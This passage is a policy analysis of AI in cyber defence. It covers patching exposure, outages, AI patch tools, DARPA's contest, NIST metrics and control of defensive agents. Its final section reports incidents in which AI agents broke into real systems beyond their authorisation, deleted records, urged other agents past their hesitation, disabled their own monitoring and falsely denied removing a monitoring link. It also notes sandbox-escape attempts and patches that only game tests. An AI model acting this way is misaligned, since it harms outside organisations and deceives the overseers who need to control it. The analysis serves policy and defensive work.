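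Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, made a similar point in September when he argued that AI favours attackers. He started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the problems of attack are technical and those of defence are political. A thief can run an agent on a hospital's server without asking anyone and move on to the next hospital if the agent crashes it, but the server's administrator can't risk her own agent crashing it.

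### A worked example of the exposure window

To see how much it matters when attacks start earlier, suppose 1,000 servers need the same patch and the number without it halves every 14 days, to 500 after 14 days and 250 after 28. Each day that attackers can exploit one unpatched server counts as one *server-day* of exposure.

If attacks begin on day *a*, the total exposure from then on is

N · (h / ln 2) · 2^(−a/h)

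where N is the number of servers, h is the half-life in days (here 14), and ln 2 is about 0.693. This is the area under the curve of unpatched servers from day *a* onwards. N · 2^(−a/h) is the number of servers still unpatched when attacks begin. The remaining factor, h / ln 2, is how much longer each of them stays unpatched on average, which comes to 20.2 days.

If attackers need 30 days to produce an exploit, they find 226 unpatched servers, and total exposure is about 4,600 server-days. If AI lets them attack from day 1, they find 952, and exposure more than quadruples to about 19,200 server-days, even though the owners patch no more slowly.

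| Half-life of patching | Attacks from day 30 | Attacks from day 7 | Attacks from day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 4,600 | 14,300 | 19,200 |
| 7 days | 500 | 5,000 | 9,100 |
| 3.8 days | 20 | 1,500 | 4,600 |

If attacks began on day 1, the owners would have to cut the half-life from 14 days to about 4 to bring exposure back to 4,600 server-days. They could also use temporary filters. If these worked perfectly on four-fifths of the servers from the first day, exposure would fall to about 3,800 server-days even if no one patched sooner.

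The 14 days are only an illustration. Verizon's figures, a half-life of 55 days and attacks from day 5, would give a worse result of about 74,500 server-days for the same servers.

The formula assumes that patching starts on the day of release and that each unpatched server is equally likely to be patched on any given day. The hospital's server doesn't fit this, because nobody could have patched it in the first week. The formula also assumes that attacks never stop, that news of them doesn't make owners patch faster, and that every server matters equally. It measures only the opportunity for attack, so 19,200 server-days could mean hundreds of break-ins or none.

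The most misleading assumption is that every server eventually gets patched. Suppose the owners of 50 of the 1,000 servers have forgotten about them. Over a year those 50 add 18,250 server-days of exposure, about as much as the other 950 combined. If everyone else cut their half-life to 3.8 days, total exposure would fall by only 38%, compared with 76% if there were no forgotten servers. In November the NCSC was seeing AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses, which forgotten servers would probably still have.

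Attacks can also begin before a patch exists. The first recorded attempt on PHP2Shell came four days before its patch. In this example, a four-day gap would add 4,000 server-days, which faster installation could not reduce.

### The outages of 11–17 November

After AISI's December result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The administrator could patch that quickly by skipping her week of tests, but an untested patch might stop prescriptions from reaching the pharmacy.

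In the week before the senators wrote, several large American organisations had outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations that they gave.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
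| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified communication | Happened "during scheduled routine maintenance" |

Clayton gave a more specific explanation for the NSA's outage. He told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA that day. His account and the agency's can both be true, since installing security patches is a common reason for scheduled maintenance. Cantwell and Rounds asked his task force the same day to help organisations protect their systems faster.

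According to Stanciuc, three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed that week's outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. The companies have not confirmed this publicly. JPMorgan's explanation of a "software bug" is consistent with this claim, because a hurried patch can contain a bug.

Microsoft's case fits less well because the company began installing the defective network fix in the summer, well before the PHP alert, and said that neither AI nor agents caused the outage. It has not said what the fix was for.

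The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that anyone had caused them deliberately. The companies also said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Even if the unnamed sources are right, several organisations may have made separate mistakes under the same pressure to patch quickly, rather than suffering a single fault that spread from one to the next.

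The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has attributed to security patching. It shows that patching can cause an outage, but one example doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody reports on the patches that go in without incident. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials consider the risk a general one, and warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime.

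A larger number of fixes could make outages more likely even if each fix were as reliable as before. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a given bank, independently of the others. If the bank used all the affected products, an update with 170 fixes would break something important 1.7% of the time, and one with 1,400 fixes would do so 13% of the time. The bank might install all 1,400 in a handful of packages, so most of the extra work would be in testing, the step people cut when they are in a hurry.

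### When defenders benefit from going first

Defenders have an advantage that these figures leave out. A software company can scan its code with AI before releasing it, when attackers have not yet seen the program. Each flaw it repairs is permanently gone from every copy with the repair, so attackers have to keep finding unrepaired ones.

How much it helps for developers to fix flaws first depends on whether attackers would have found the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the developers find and fix 30. If an attacker then searches with a completely different method, about 30% of the flaws he would have found are already gone. If he uses the same model in the same way as the developers, nearly all of the flaws he would have found are gone. The PHP case is somewhat encouraging, since Calif and Wiz independently found the same two flaws.

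AISI tried this approach on a test version of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several advanced models to look for faulty settings. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But AISI has unusually skilled staff and was free to change the system it was examining. A small utility that buys its software from a supplier may have neither advantage.

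The argument that AI helps defenders is strongest where one organisation controls both the repair and its installation. A browser maker can send an update to every user overnight, and an online email service can patch its own servers without its customers doing anything. There, AI may already be helping defenders more than attackers. If so, the senators' broader statement that "our defenses" are not keeping pace would be wrong for these products.

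Repairing flaws works less well when developers keep adding new code, because new code brings new flaws, and repairs can too. Faulty settings are harder to eliminate than flaws in a program, since each organisation makes its own mistakes and has to correct them separately. Attackers can also learn from a patch before it is installed.

According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC expects a "forced correction", in which AI exposes decades of accumulated weaknesses and organisations have to install a rush of updates. The rush should eventually ease if developers fix old flaws faster than they create new ones. Until then, organisations that can't keep up will be more exposed, which supports the senators' narrower claim about "many organizations".

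Going first gives defenders no advantage on unmaintained systems. AI can find a flaw in a hospital scanner whose maker closed ten years ago, but there may be nobody to write a patch, and other hospitals with that scanner would stay exposed. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to find out which of their systems can be reached from the internet and to disconnect as many as possible, especially old ones. The Record reports that the British NCSC has gone further, warning that some old technologies may no longer be viable if their owners cannot secure them, in which case the hospital would have to buy a new scanner.

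## Defensive AI and the proposed grand challenge

The grand challenge is meant to show that defensive AI can protect systems sooner. By 2026, AI was fast and fairly reliable at finding flaws and drafting repairs. Most of the delay comes afterwards, when people have to check, accept and install a repair.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose two volunteers maintain a free software library that opens scanned images, and a hospital's prescription system uses it to display faxed prescriptions. Each image file begins with its width and height. For a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at one byte per pixel, the library reserves 1,000,000 bytes of memory. If the file contains 1,200,000 bytes, the library copies them all, and the last 200,000 overwrite whatever was stored after the reserved memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to run a program on the hospital's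 server.

A defensive AI system first has to find this flaw. The older automatic method, *fuzzing*, feeds a program huge numbers of altered files until one makes it crash, and it still works well on this kind of mistake. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested an ordinary fuzzer on 63 flaws that organisers had planted for a contest between AI systems. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

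Language models can find some flaws that fuzzing misses, because they can read code and work out what it is supposed to do. They also make fuzzing quicker to set up. According to the security company Trail of Bits, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for the widely used compression library zlib in a day, work that used to take skilled researchers weeks.

Next, the system has to confirm that the flaw is real, because the model may have missed a check elsewhere in the program that already rejects oversized files. The system builds an oversized file and opens it with the library. If the library crashes, the file is a *proof of vulnerability*, which the volunteers can try themselves.

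*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that NIST researchers co-wrote, reports that by October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. Open-weight models could find and confirm flaws with similar independence within months. The reviewers credited an agent with a task only if most of its results held up.

The system then writes a patch, which here could be one line that compares the two sizes and rejects the file if they differ. In early 2024 an AI system at Google fixed 15% of the bugs it worked on, according to Google's *Scaling security with AI* (2024). A more recent system, PatchAgent, repaired over 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities, according to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). The two systems worked on different bugs, so the percentages are not an exact measure of progress. The survey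 also cites a benchmark on which the most advanced agents were notably better at patching vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which would favour defenders if it holds outside the benchmark.

A patch can pass the usual automatic test without fixing the bug. That test opens the crash file again and runs the project's existing tests. Suppose the AI's patch just rejects every image exactly 1,000 pixels wide, including the crash file. The file no longer causes a crash, and the existing tests pass if none of them uses an image of that width. An attacker could still trigger the bug with an image 1,001 pixels wide.

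*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes several such tricks, including patches that block a single input or disable the affected feature. A patch that passes the test without fixing the flaw can be worse than no patch, because people stop looking for the flaw.

Human reviewers can catch these patches, but slowly. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding tools try to repair the 63 planted flaws, for a total of $341 in AI fees. Two people then spent two person-weeks checking by hand the patches that had passed the automatic tests. Human programmers make similar mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

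### Maintainers with more reports than time

The AI system sends its report and patch to the two volunteers. They have to read both, because they may know something the AI doesn't. For example, one old fax machine might always add a few harmless bytes to its files, and a patch that rejected files with extra bytes would stop that machine's prescriptions from appearing.

The volunteers may also get several reports of the same flaw. When many people have the same AI models, one flaw in a popular library can be "described five different ways from five reporters in one week", according to the website of the repair project Akrites, quoted in Wheeler (2026). The volunteers have to work out that the reports describe the same flaw before they can start on it.

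There is some evidence of a backlog. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found with the model were still unpatched, according to the House members' letter posted by Rep. Latta's office. Many of those flaws had probably been found recently, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast developers patch. In June, Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said that under 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws confirmed in recent months had been patched.

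Public records look less alarming. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably, so developers seem to be fixing many more flaws about as quickly as before. But people who find a flaw often keep it private until there is a patch, so the records may leave out much of the backlog. The time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably either, which is reason for caution about claims that attackers already exploit flaws sooner.

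People who find a software flaw commonly give its maintainers 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. This practice relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year. That estimate may be out of date, because Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaws within months.

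Akrites tries to reduce the load on the maintainers. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in June with founding members that include Anthropic, Google, JPMorgan and OpenAI. A shared team handles the reports and works with maintainers on repairs, so maintainers deal with one partner instead of many strangers. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as one. Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, stresses that this is a last resort. The two volunteers are still active, so Akrites would not replace them, however overworked they are.

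A coalition called Athena does similar work. By mid-June it had processed over 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches for about 500 projects, according to Particle.news' *Athena Coalition Launches To Fix AI-Found Open-Source Flaws Before Exploits*. Some of the findings will have been duplicates or false alarms, so the share of real flaws left unrepaired may be lower than nine in ten.

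### Temporary protection

Once the volunteers accept the patch, the hospital needs 20 days to test it and wait for a restart. In the meantime, the hospital could use a temporary protection, such as a filter in front of the prescription server that rejects any image containing more data than its stated size allows. An administrator can add the filter in minutes without restarting the server, and remove it just as quickly if real prescriptions stop arriving.

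This explains why the senators ask for ways to protect exposed systems "immediately" as well as for permanent fixes. Immediate protection could also help organisations without technical staff more than any other part of the request. A company that runs filters for thousands of customers can add a rule for all of them at once, as Cloudflare and others did for PHP, without the customers having to do anything.

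The hospital's filter checks only what passes through it, so an attacker might send the image by email or hide it inside a compressed archive. Some harmful requests look just like ordinary ones, and no rule can separate them. A filter can also reveal the flaw, because anyone who sees a rule about oversized images can guess what to look for. Athena planned to send out network protections before it disclosed a flaw, which helps only if the recipients keep the rules secret.

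The hospital might also put off the patch once the filter is running. It still needs the patch, because if somebody removes the filter two years later while replacing equipment, attackers can exploit the flaw again.

When filtering won't work, the hospital can disconnect the server from the internet, or switch off the image feature for a few weeks and have staff read faxes on paper. These measures are more reliable than a filter but make daily work harder. In May, the House members asked for federal help with temporary measures and patch testing for operators with old systems or few security staff.

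### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The senators name the Open Secure AI Alliance as an effort to build on. The chipmaker NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance had more than 120 members by early August.

The members of the Open Secure AI Alliance share AI models and security tools that anyone can inspect, change and run on their own computers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* supports this approach with the example of the break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff had to use an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

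Some of the contributed tools find or repair ordinary software flaws. Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find possible bugs, generate arguments for and against each one, and prove which are real. A project from IBM and Red Hat adds digital signatures to patches so a hospital can check where a patch came from.

Most of the Alliance's description of itself, however, is about making AI agents safe. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* covers agents' identity, permissions, containment and recovery. The Alliance's first joint proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would let companies report AI incidents and near misses in confidence and learn from each other's reports. It is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

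The Alliance therefore fits the senators' second priority, securing defensive agents, better than their first. Akrites is closer to the first, but the senators don't mention it. This omission may matter little, since the Linux Foundation runs both and NVIDIA describes the Alliance as building on Akrites. The Alliance's site gives no budget, deadline or target number of repairs, and its members contribute what they choose.

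OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when the Alliance moved. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the refusal to his worry that people would use open-weight models as weapons, and that he argued for mandatory safety tests of all models. NVIDIA sells chips that run open-weight models, and in its launch statement it urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on those models. Clayton's task force could use the Alliance's tools without adopting its position on that dispute.

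### Operation Patchlight

*Operation Patchlight* (2025), the senators' model for the grand challenge, is more specific about money and tasks. The proposal, which AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote for the Institute for Progress, sets out two programmes, "Fix" and "Empower".

Fix would use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. AI companies would give maintainers early access to new models, free or at low cost. Many projects lack the people to use this access, so government and philanthropy would also pay non-profits to search the most important code, check the patches by hand and talk to the maintainers. One candidate is Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that has since provided seed money for Akrites.

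Empower is for the people who install patches, often a single administrator or a small team. The government would make $1 billion in quick grants to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for these administrators. Brundage imagines an assistant that works through email and other familiar programs. When a patch conflicts with a hospital's own software, the assistant would suggest changes to make them work together and write the documentation.

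| Part of Operation Patchlight | Amount | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix | $1.4 billion: $100 million in late 2025, $300 million in 2026, $1 billion in 2027 | Open-source maintainers and security non-profits |
| Empower | $1 billion in grants | Companies and non-profits that build tools |
| Free or cheaper AI for defenders | At least $1 billion a year for five years, at list prices | AI companies, with CISA overseeing who qualifies |

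The first two rows make up the $2.4 billion that Brundage proposes to spend over three years. Much of that period has passed, and AI companies have started some of the Fix work themselves, as OpenAI did with the programme that led to the PHP discovery. Empower is now the more neglected half, and it addresses the longer delay. Brundage cites a figure of 491 days for the average time hospitals take to apply critical security updates to their equipment.

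In the hospital with the 20-day wait, such an assistant might cut the two days spent looking for affected machines and much of the week of testing, but it could not give permission for a restart. It would also do little for a clinic with no administrator, because nobody there would read its suggestions. That clinic would do better with a supplier that installs patches for it.

Both programmes also depend on someone being allowed to look for the flaws. Anyone is free to examine open-source code, but not a water company's login page. Thacker (2026) points out in *Operation Floodlight* that many flaws in the internet-facing software of American infrastructure fall outside every programme that invites outsiders to report them. A researcher who notices such a flaw may not know whom to tell or whether testing it would be legal.

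### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In a grand challenge, a sponsor sets a difficult and specific goal, announces in advance how it will judge success, and lets many teams pursue the goal in their own way. The sponsor usually awards prizes for results instead of funding the most promising proposal. The best-known sponsor is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, whose first grand challenge, in 2004, was a race for self-driving cars. In 2016 it held the first hacking tournament in which only machines competed (DARPA, 2016). The senators use the term more loosely and mention neither prizes nor competing teams.

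The nearest precedent is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025. Each team built an AI system to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that an AI model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested their fuzzer on planted flaws from the challenge.

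| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws that at least one team found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws that at least one team patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These figures come from announcements by DARPA (2024) and from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which also reports that teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the same teams could probably do much better now.

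DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of one success in any of four tasks, which included proving a flaw and judging somebody else's report. People sometimes mistake it for the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total. Dividing that by the 43 planted flaws they patched gives about $8,300 per repair. A single team's cost per repair would be lower, because several teams often patched the same flaw. These figures exclude the engineers' pay and the prizes, which totaled $29.5 million according to DARPA's 2024 announcement.

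Reliability mattered more than cleverness in the contest. Zhang and colleagues found that the winner, Team Atlanta, gained most of its lead after its two closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Another system produced over 1,200 proofs of one flaw and then crashed. A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws, and a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

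DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and it offered another $1.4 million for using them on important programs. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of that money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They first had to rebuild parts of their systems to produce reports that people could read, because the contest reports had gone only to a scoring program.

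Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take up the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the AI would work in their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and some wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success working with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. The contest produced good tools but gave water companies no new reason to use them. The senators' idea of testing in participating hospitals and utilities from the start could help.

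Anyone can download the tools, including attackers. A program that finds and confirms flaws does much of an attacker's work, and Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that it could give attackers an advantage. Keeping such tools secret would probably achieve less than in 2023, since criminals already had Artex and open-weight models that can find and confirm flaws. Lbath and colleagues class patching as mainly defensive, unlike finding and confirming flaws. A new challenge that paid for better patches, tests and installation would help attackers less than another contest in finding flaws.

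### Measuring time to protection

The senators would measure the time until systems are protected, whereas DARPA's contest ended when an AI system submitted a patch, which nobody had to install. In the PHP case, the patch came 81 days after Calif's discovery. A hospital that took another 20 days to install it would have been unprotected for 101 days. The 45 minutes an AI system needs to draft a patch are negligible by comparison, so the senators' goal is better than DARPA's.

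They want NIST to develop independent ways of measuring the speed and reliability of fixes. Measuring speed requires a start date that nobody can adjust. Otherwise, a company could withhold a finding until the fix was ready and report that day as the date of discovery. Finders could establish the start date by filing a sealed report with NIST as soon as they confirm a flaw.

Deciding when protection begins is harder. A tester could attack the hospital's live system, or an exact copy if a crash would endanger patients, and check that the attack fails and prescriptions still reach the pharmacy. NIST could record one date for temporary protection, such as a filter, and another for the permanent fix. If a filter alone were enough, an organisation could score well without patching anything.

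The average time to protection can mislead if it leaves out systems that are still exposed. Suppose ten hospitals take part. Seven are protected after 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, and three are still exposed after 90. The average for the seven is 3.6 days. If the other three count as 90 days each, the average for all ten is 29.5 days, and it keeps rising while they remain exposed. The median for all ten is 4.5 days, which obscures the three exposed hospitals almost as much as the 3.6-day average does. NIST would have to publish the share of systems still exposed after a fixed time, or else participants could improve their results by giving up on the difficult ones.

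Speed can also hide bad patches. Suppose one AI tool protects systems in a day, but 20% of its patches leave the flaw open, and each of those takes another 60 days to notice and repair. A slower tool takes 5 days, and 2% of its patches fail.

| | Fast tool | Slow tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the patch is installed | 1 day | 5 days |
| Patches that leave the flaw open | 20% | 2% |
| Average time the flaw is really open | 1 + 0.20 × 60 = 13 days | 5 + 0.02 × 60 = 6.2 days |

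If NIST measured only the time until a patch was installed, the fast tool would look five times better, although its users would be exposed for twice as long. Patches written by people can also fail after installation. phpAfterShell reopened PHP2Shell's route of attack a month after PHP's emergency release. NIST would have to keep testing for months, reopen the case whenever a patch failed, and count the patches that caused outages.

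DARPA's scoring formula was reasonable, but it rewarded haste. A correct patch earned 6 points if a team submitted it at once and 3 at the deadline. A team whose submissions were half wrong lost only 6% of its score. So ten correct patches sent immediately along with ten wrong ones would earn 56.4 points, while ten correct patches sent at the deadline, with no wrong ones, would earn 30. DARPA kept the penalty low because it wanted teams to experiment, which makes sense when a wrong patch harms nobody. Even so, Theori would have finished second without its 16.3 points in penalties. NIST would need a much heavier penalty for wrong patches if they were meant for hospitals.

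One of DARPA's rules is worth copying. In the final, organisers tested each patch against every team's crash files, most of which the patch's author had never seen. A patch that rejected only images 1,000 pixels wide would have failed if another team's file was 1,001 pixels wide. Secret tests also matter for later tools. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that developers train new models on successful repair attempts. A test that accepts superficial patches would therefore lead the next models to write more of them.

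NIST would also need to know what would have happened without AI. The senators want results from "participating" systems, and the organisations that volunteer are likely to have spare staff and modern equipment. If 40 hospitals signed up, NIST could draw lots so that 20 received the tools at once and the rest six months later. Comparing the two groups over those six months would give fairly good evidence of the tools' effect. The results would apply better to small hospitals if some of the 40 had no security staff.

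Even a careful version of this measure does not capture prevention. If the hospital disconnects an old scanner, or its supplier replaces the image library with one that cannot overwrite memory, there may be no vulnerability to discover and no time to record. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed countermeasures and found that established secure design practices had the best evidence, while countermeasures built on language models were the least measured. The challenge could account for prevention by also counting the critical flaws in each participant's systems at the start and a year later.

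## Securing the AI agents used for defence

An AI agent that can repair a system can also damage it, because repair and damage require the same access. The agent has to read the code to find a flaw, run programs to confirm it, and log in to the live machines with a password or key to install the repair. The senators' second priority is to control such agents.

Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's prescription system uses an agent to repair flaws in it. The agent reads the code and works on a copy of the system that uses invented patient records. It isn't allowed to install patches, so it sends each one to an engineer, who decides whether to install it.

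The agent might make a mistake, such as writing a check so strict that faxes from one old machine stop appearing. It might also exceed its instructions, for example by finding a password for the live database in an old settings file and using it to get past a failing test, although nobody gave it that password. An outsider might mislead the agent, perhaps with a bug report that contains a hidden instruction to add a secret login, or could tamper with the model before the supplier installs it.

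The engineer might notice the strict check or the secret login when she reads the patch. But her approval doesn't protect the patients' records, because the agent read them before it proposed the patch. To prevent the agent from reading the records, the supplier has to make sure it can't get the password.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 OpenAI set up a process for publishing cases in which its models acted without authorisation or evaded oversight. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called it a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary". OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data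 from a government website that had at first rejected its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, but they went ahead anyway.

On 18 June an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. OpenAI's review also found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes,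 2026). The known harm was therefore small, but OpenAI did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to show further delays in Canberra.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. Agents can evidently be misled by other agents as well as by outsiders. Some took up goals from other agents, and when one hesitated because the action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

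Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

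The UK's AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts to compromise real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had authorised the agents to attack only its simulated networks. These 19 attempts are separate from OpenAI's 19 published cases.

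Most of the break-ins happened during attack exercises with safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent doing repairs would misbehave. Two smaller cases from October are closer to defensive work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, taking an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to do so. Another agent, assigned to migrate a program, removed the program's link to a monitoring system and then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour. The false denial is a good example of the senators' concern about agents that "conceal unauthorized activity". Their own examples of unauthorised behaviour, the Qwen test and the agents in bank accounts, do not include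 an agent lying about what it did.

### What "tens of thousands of incidents" counts

The figure in the senators' October letter matches one that Mills reported on 26 September from unnamed sources, with a similar list of behaviours. The figure covers steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, both in internal tests and in the real world. It includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

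The total is large partly because companies run so many tests. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could pass only by escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

The count also depends heavily on how serious an event must be to be included. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. The senators' figure is credible as a count of misbehaviour, but readers could easily mistake it for the number of break-ins.

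### The requested standards and NIST's work

NIST's general standards already cover most of the senators' list, and the agency has begun work specifically on agents. In January 2026 its testing centre, CAISI (2026), asked the public how to secure agents against hijacking, backdoors and other attacks. According to CIO Dive, the questions covered technical controls and how mature incident detection methods are. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

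The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a review of the responses, refers to three NIST documents. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls. SP 800-207 describes "zero trust", in which a system checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. SP 800-218A covers the secure development of generative AI.

The table applies the senators' requests to the supplier's agent.

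| Requested standard | What the supplier would have to do | NIST material to build on | How an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated test environments | Give the agent a copy of the system with no route to the internet or the hospital | Separate test environments in SP 800-53 | Try to reach outside machines from the copy |
| Limits on access | Remove every password and permission the agent doesn't need | "Least privilege" in SP 800-53; SP 800-207 | Log in as the agent and try to install a patch |
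| Continuous monitoring | Record the agent's actions and have someone ready to stop it | Continuous monitoring in SP 800-53 | Stage a forbidden action and time the response |
| Supply-chain checks | List the model and tools, and approve each new version | Supply-chain controls in SP 800-53; SP 800-218A | Compare the installed files with the approved ones |
| Explainable behaviour | Keep the agent's reasons for each change | A 2021 report on explainable AI | No agreed test |
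| Independent testing | Let outsiders try the agent on unfamiliar tasks | The testing centre's hijacking tests | Repeat the tests with new tasks |
| Audits | Keep complete logs of requests, approvals and installations | Audit controls in SP 800-53 | Trace a random sample of patches from request to installation |

Much of this is already official advice in Australia. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, recommended isolation, minimal permissions, monitoring, testing and audits for AI agents. It also recommended human approval for high-impact actions, a measure the senators do not mention.

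**Isolation and access.** The evidence is strongest for isolation. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Those environments were supposed to be offline, so someone has to test the connection rather than rely on a written assurance. The supplier's engineer can preserve the isolation by carrying approved patches to the live system herself.

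Limiting the permissions that the supplier gives its agent would not have prevented the cryptocurrency payment, because the model found the wallet's details publicly available. The supplier also has to search for passwords left where the agent could find them. A tester could leave a decoy password in the copy and see whether the agent tries to use it.

The senators' list omits one easy precaution, which is to let the supplier's agent stop and report when it can't repair a flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

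The October cases show why monitoring systems should run where the agent cannot change them. Someone also has to act on the alerts. One OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that monitors also make mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 104 alarms a day. Only four or five would be real, so staff might soon stop reading them.

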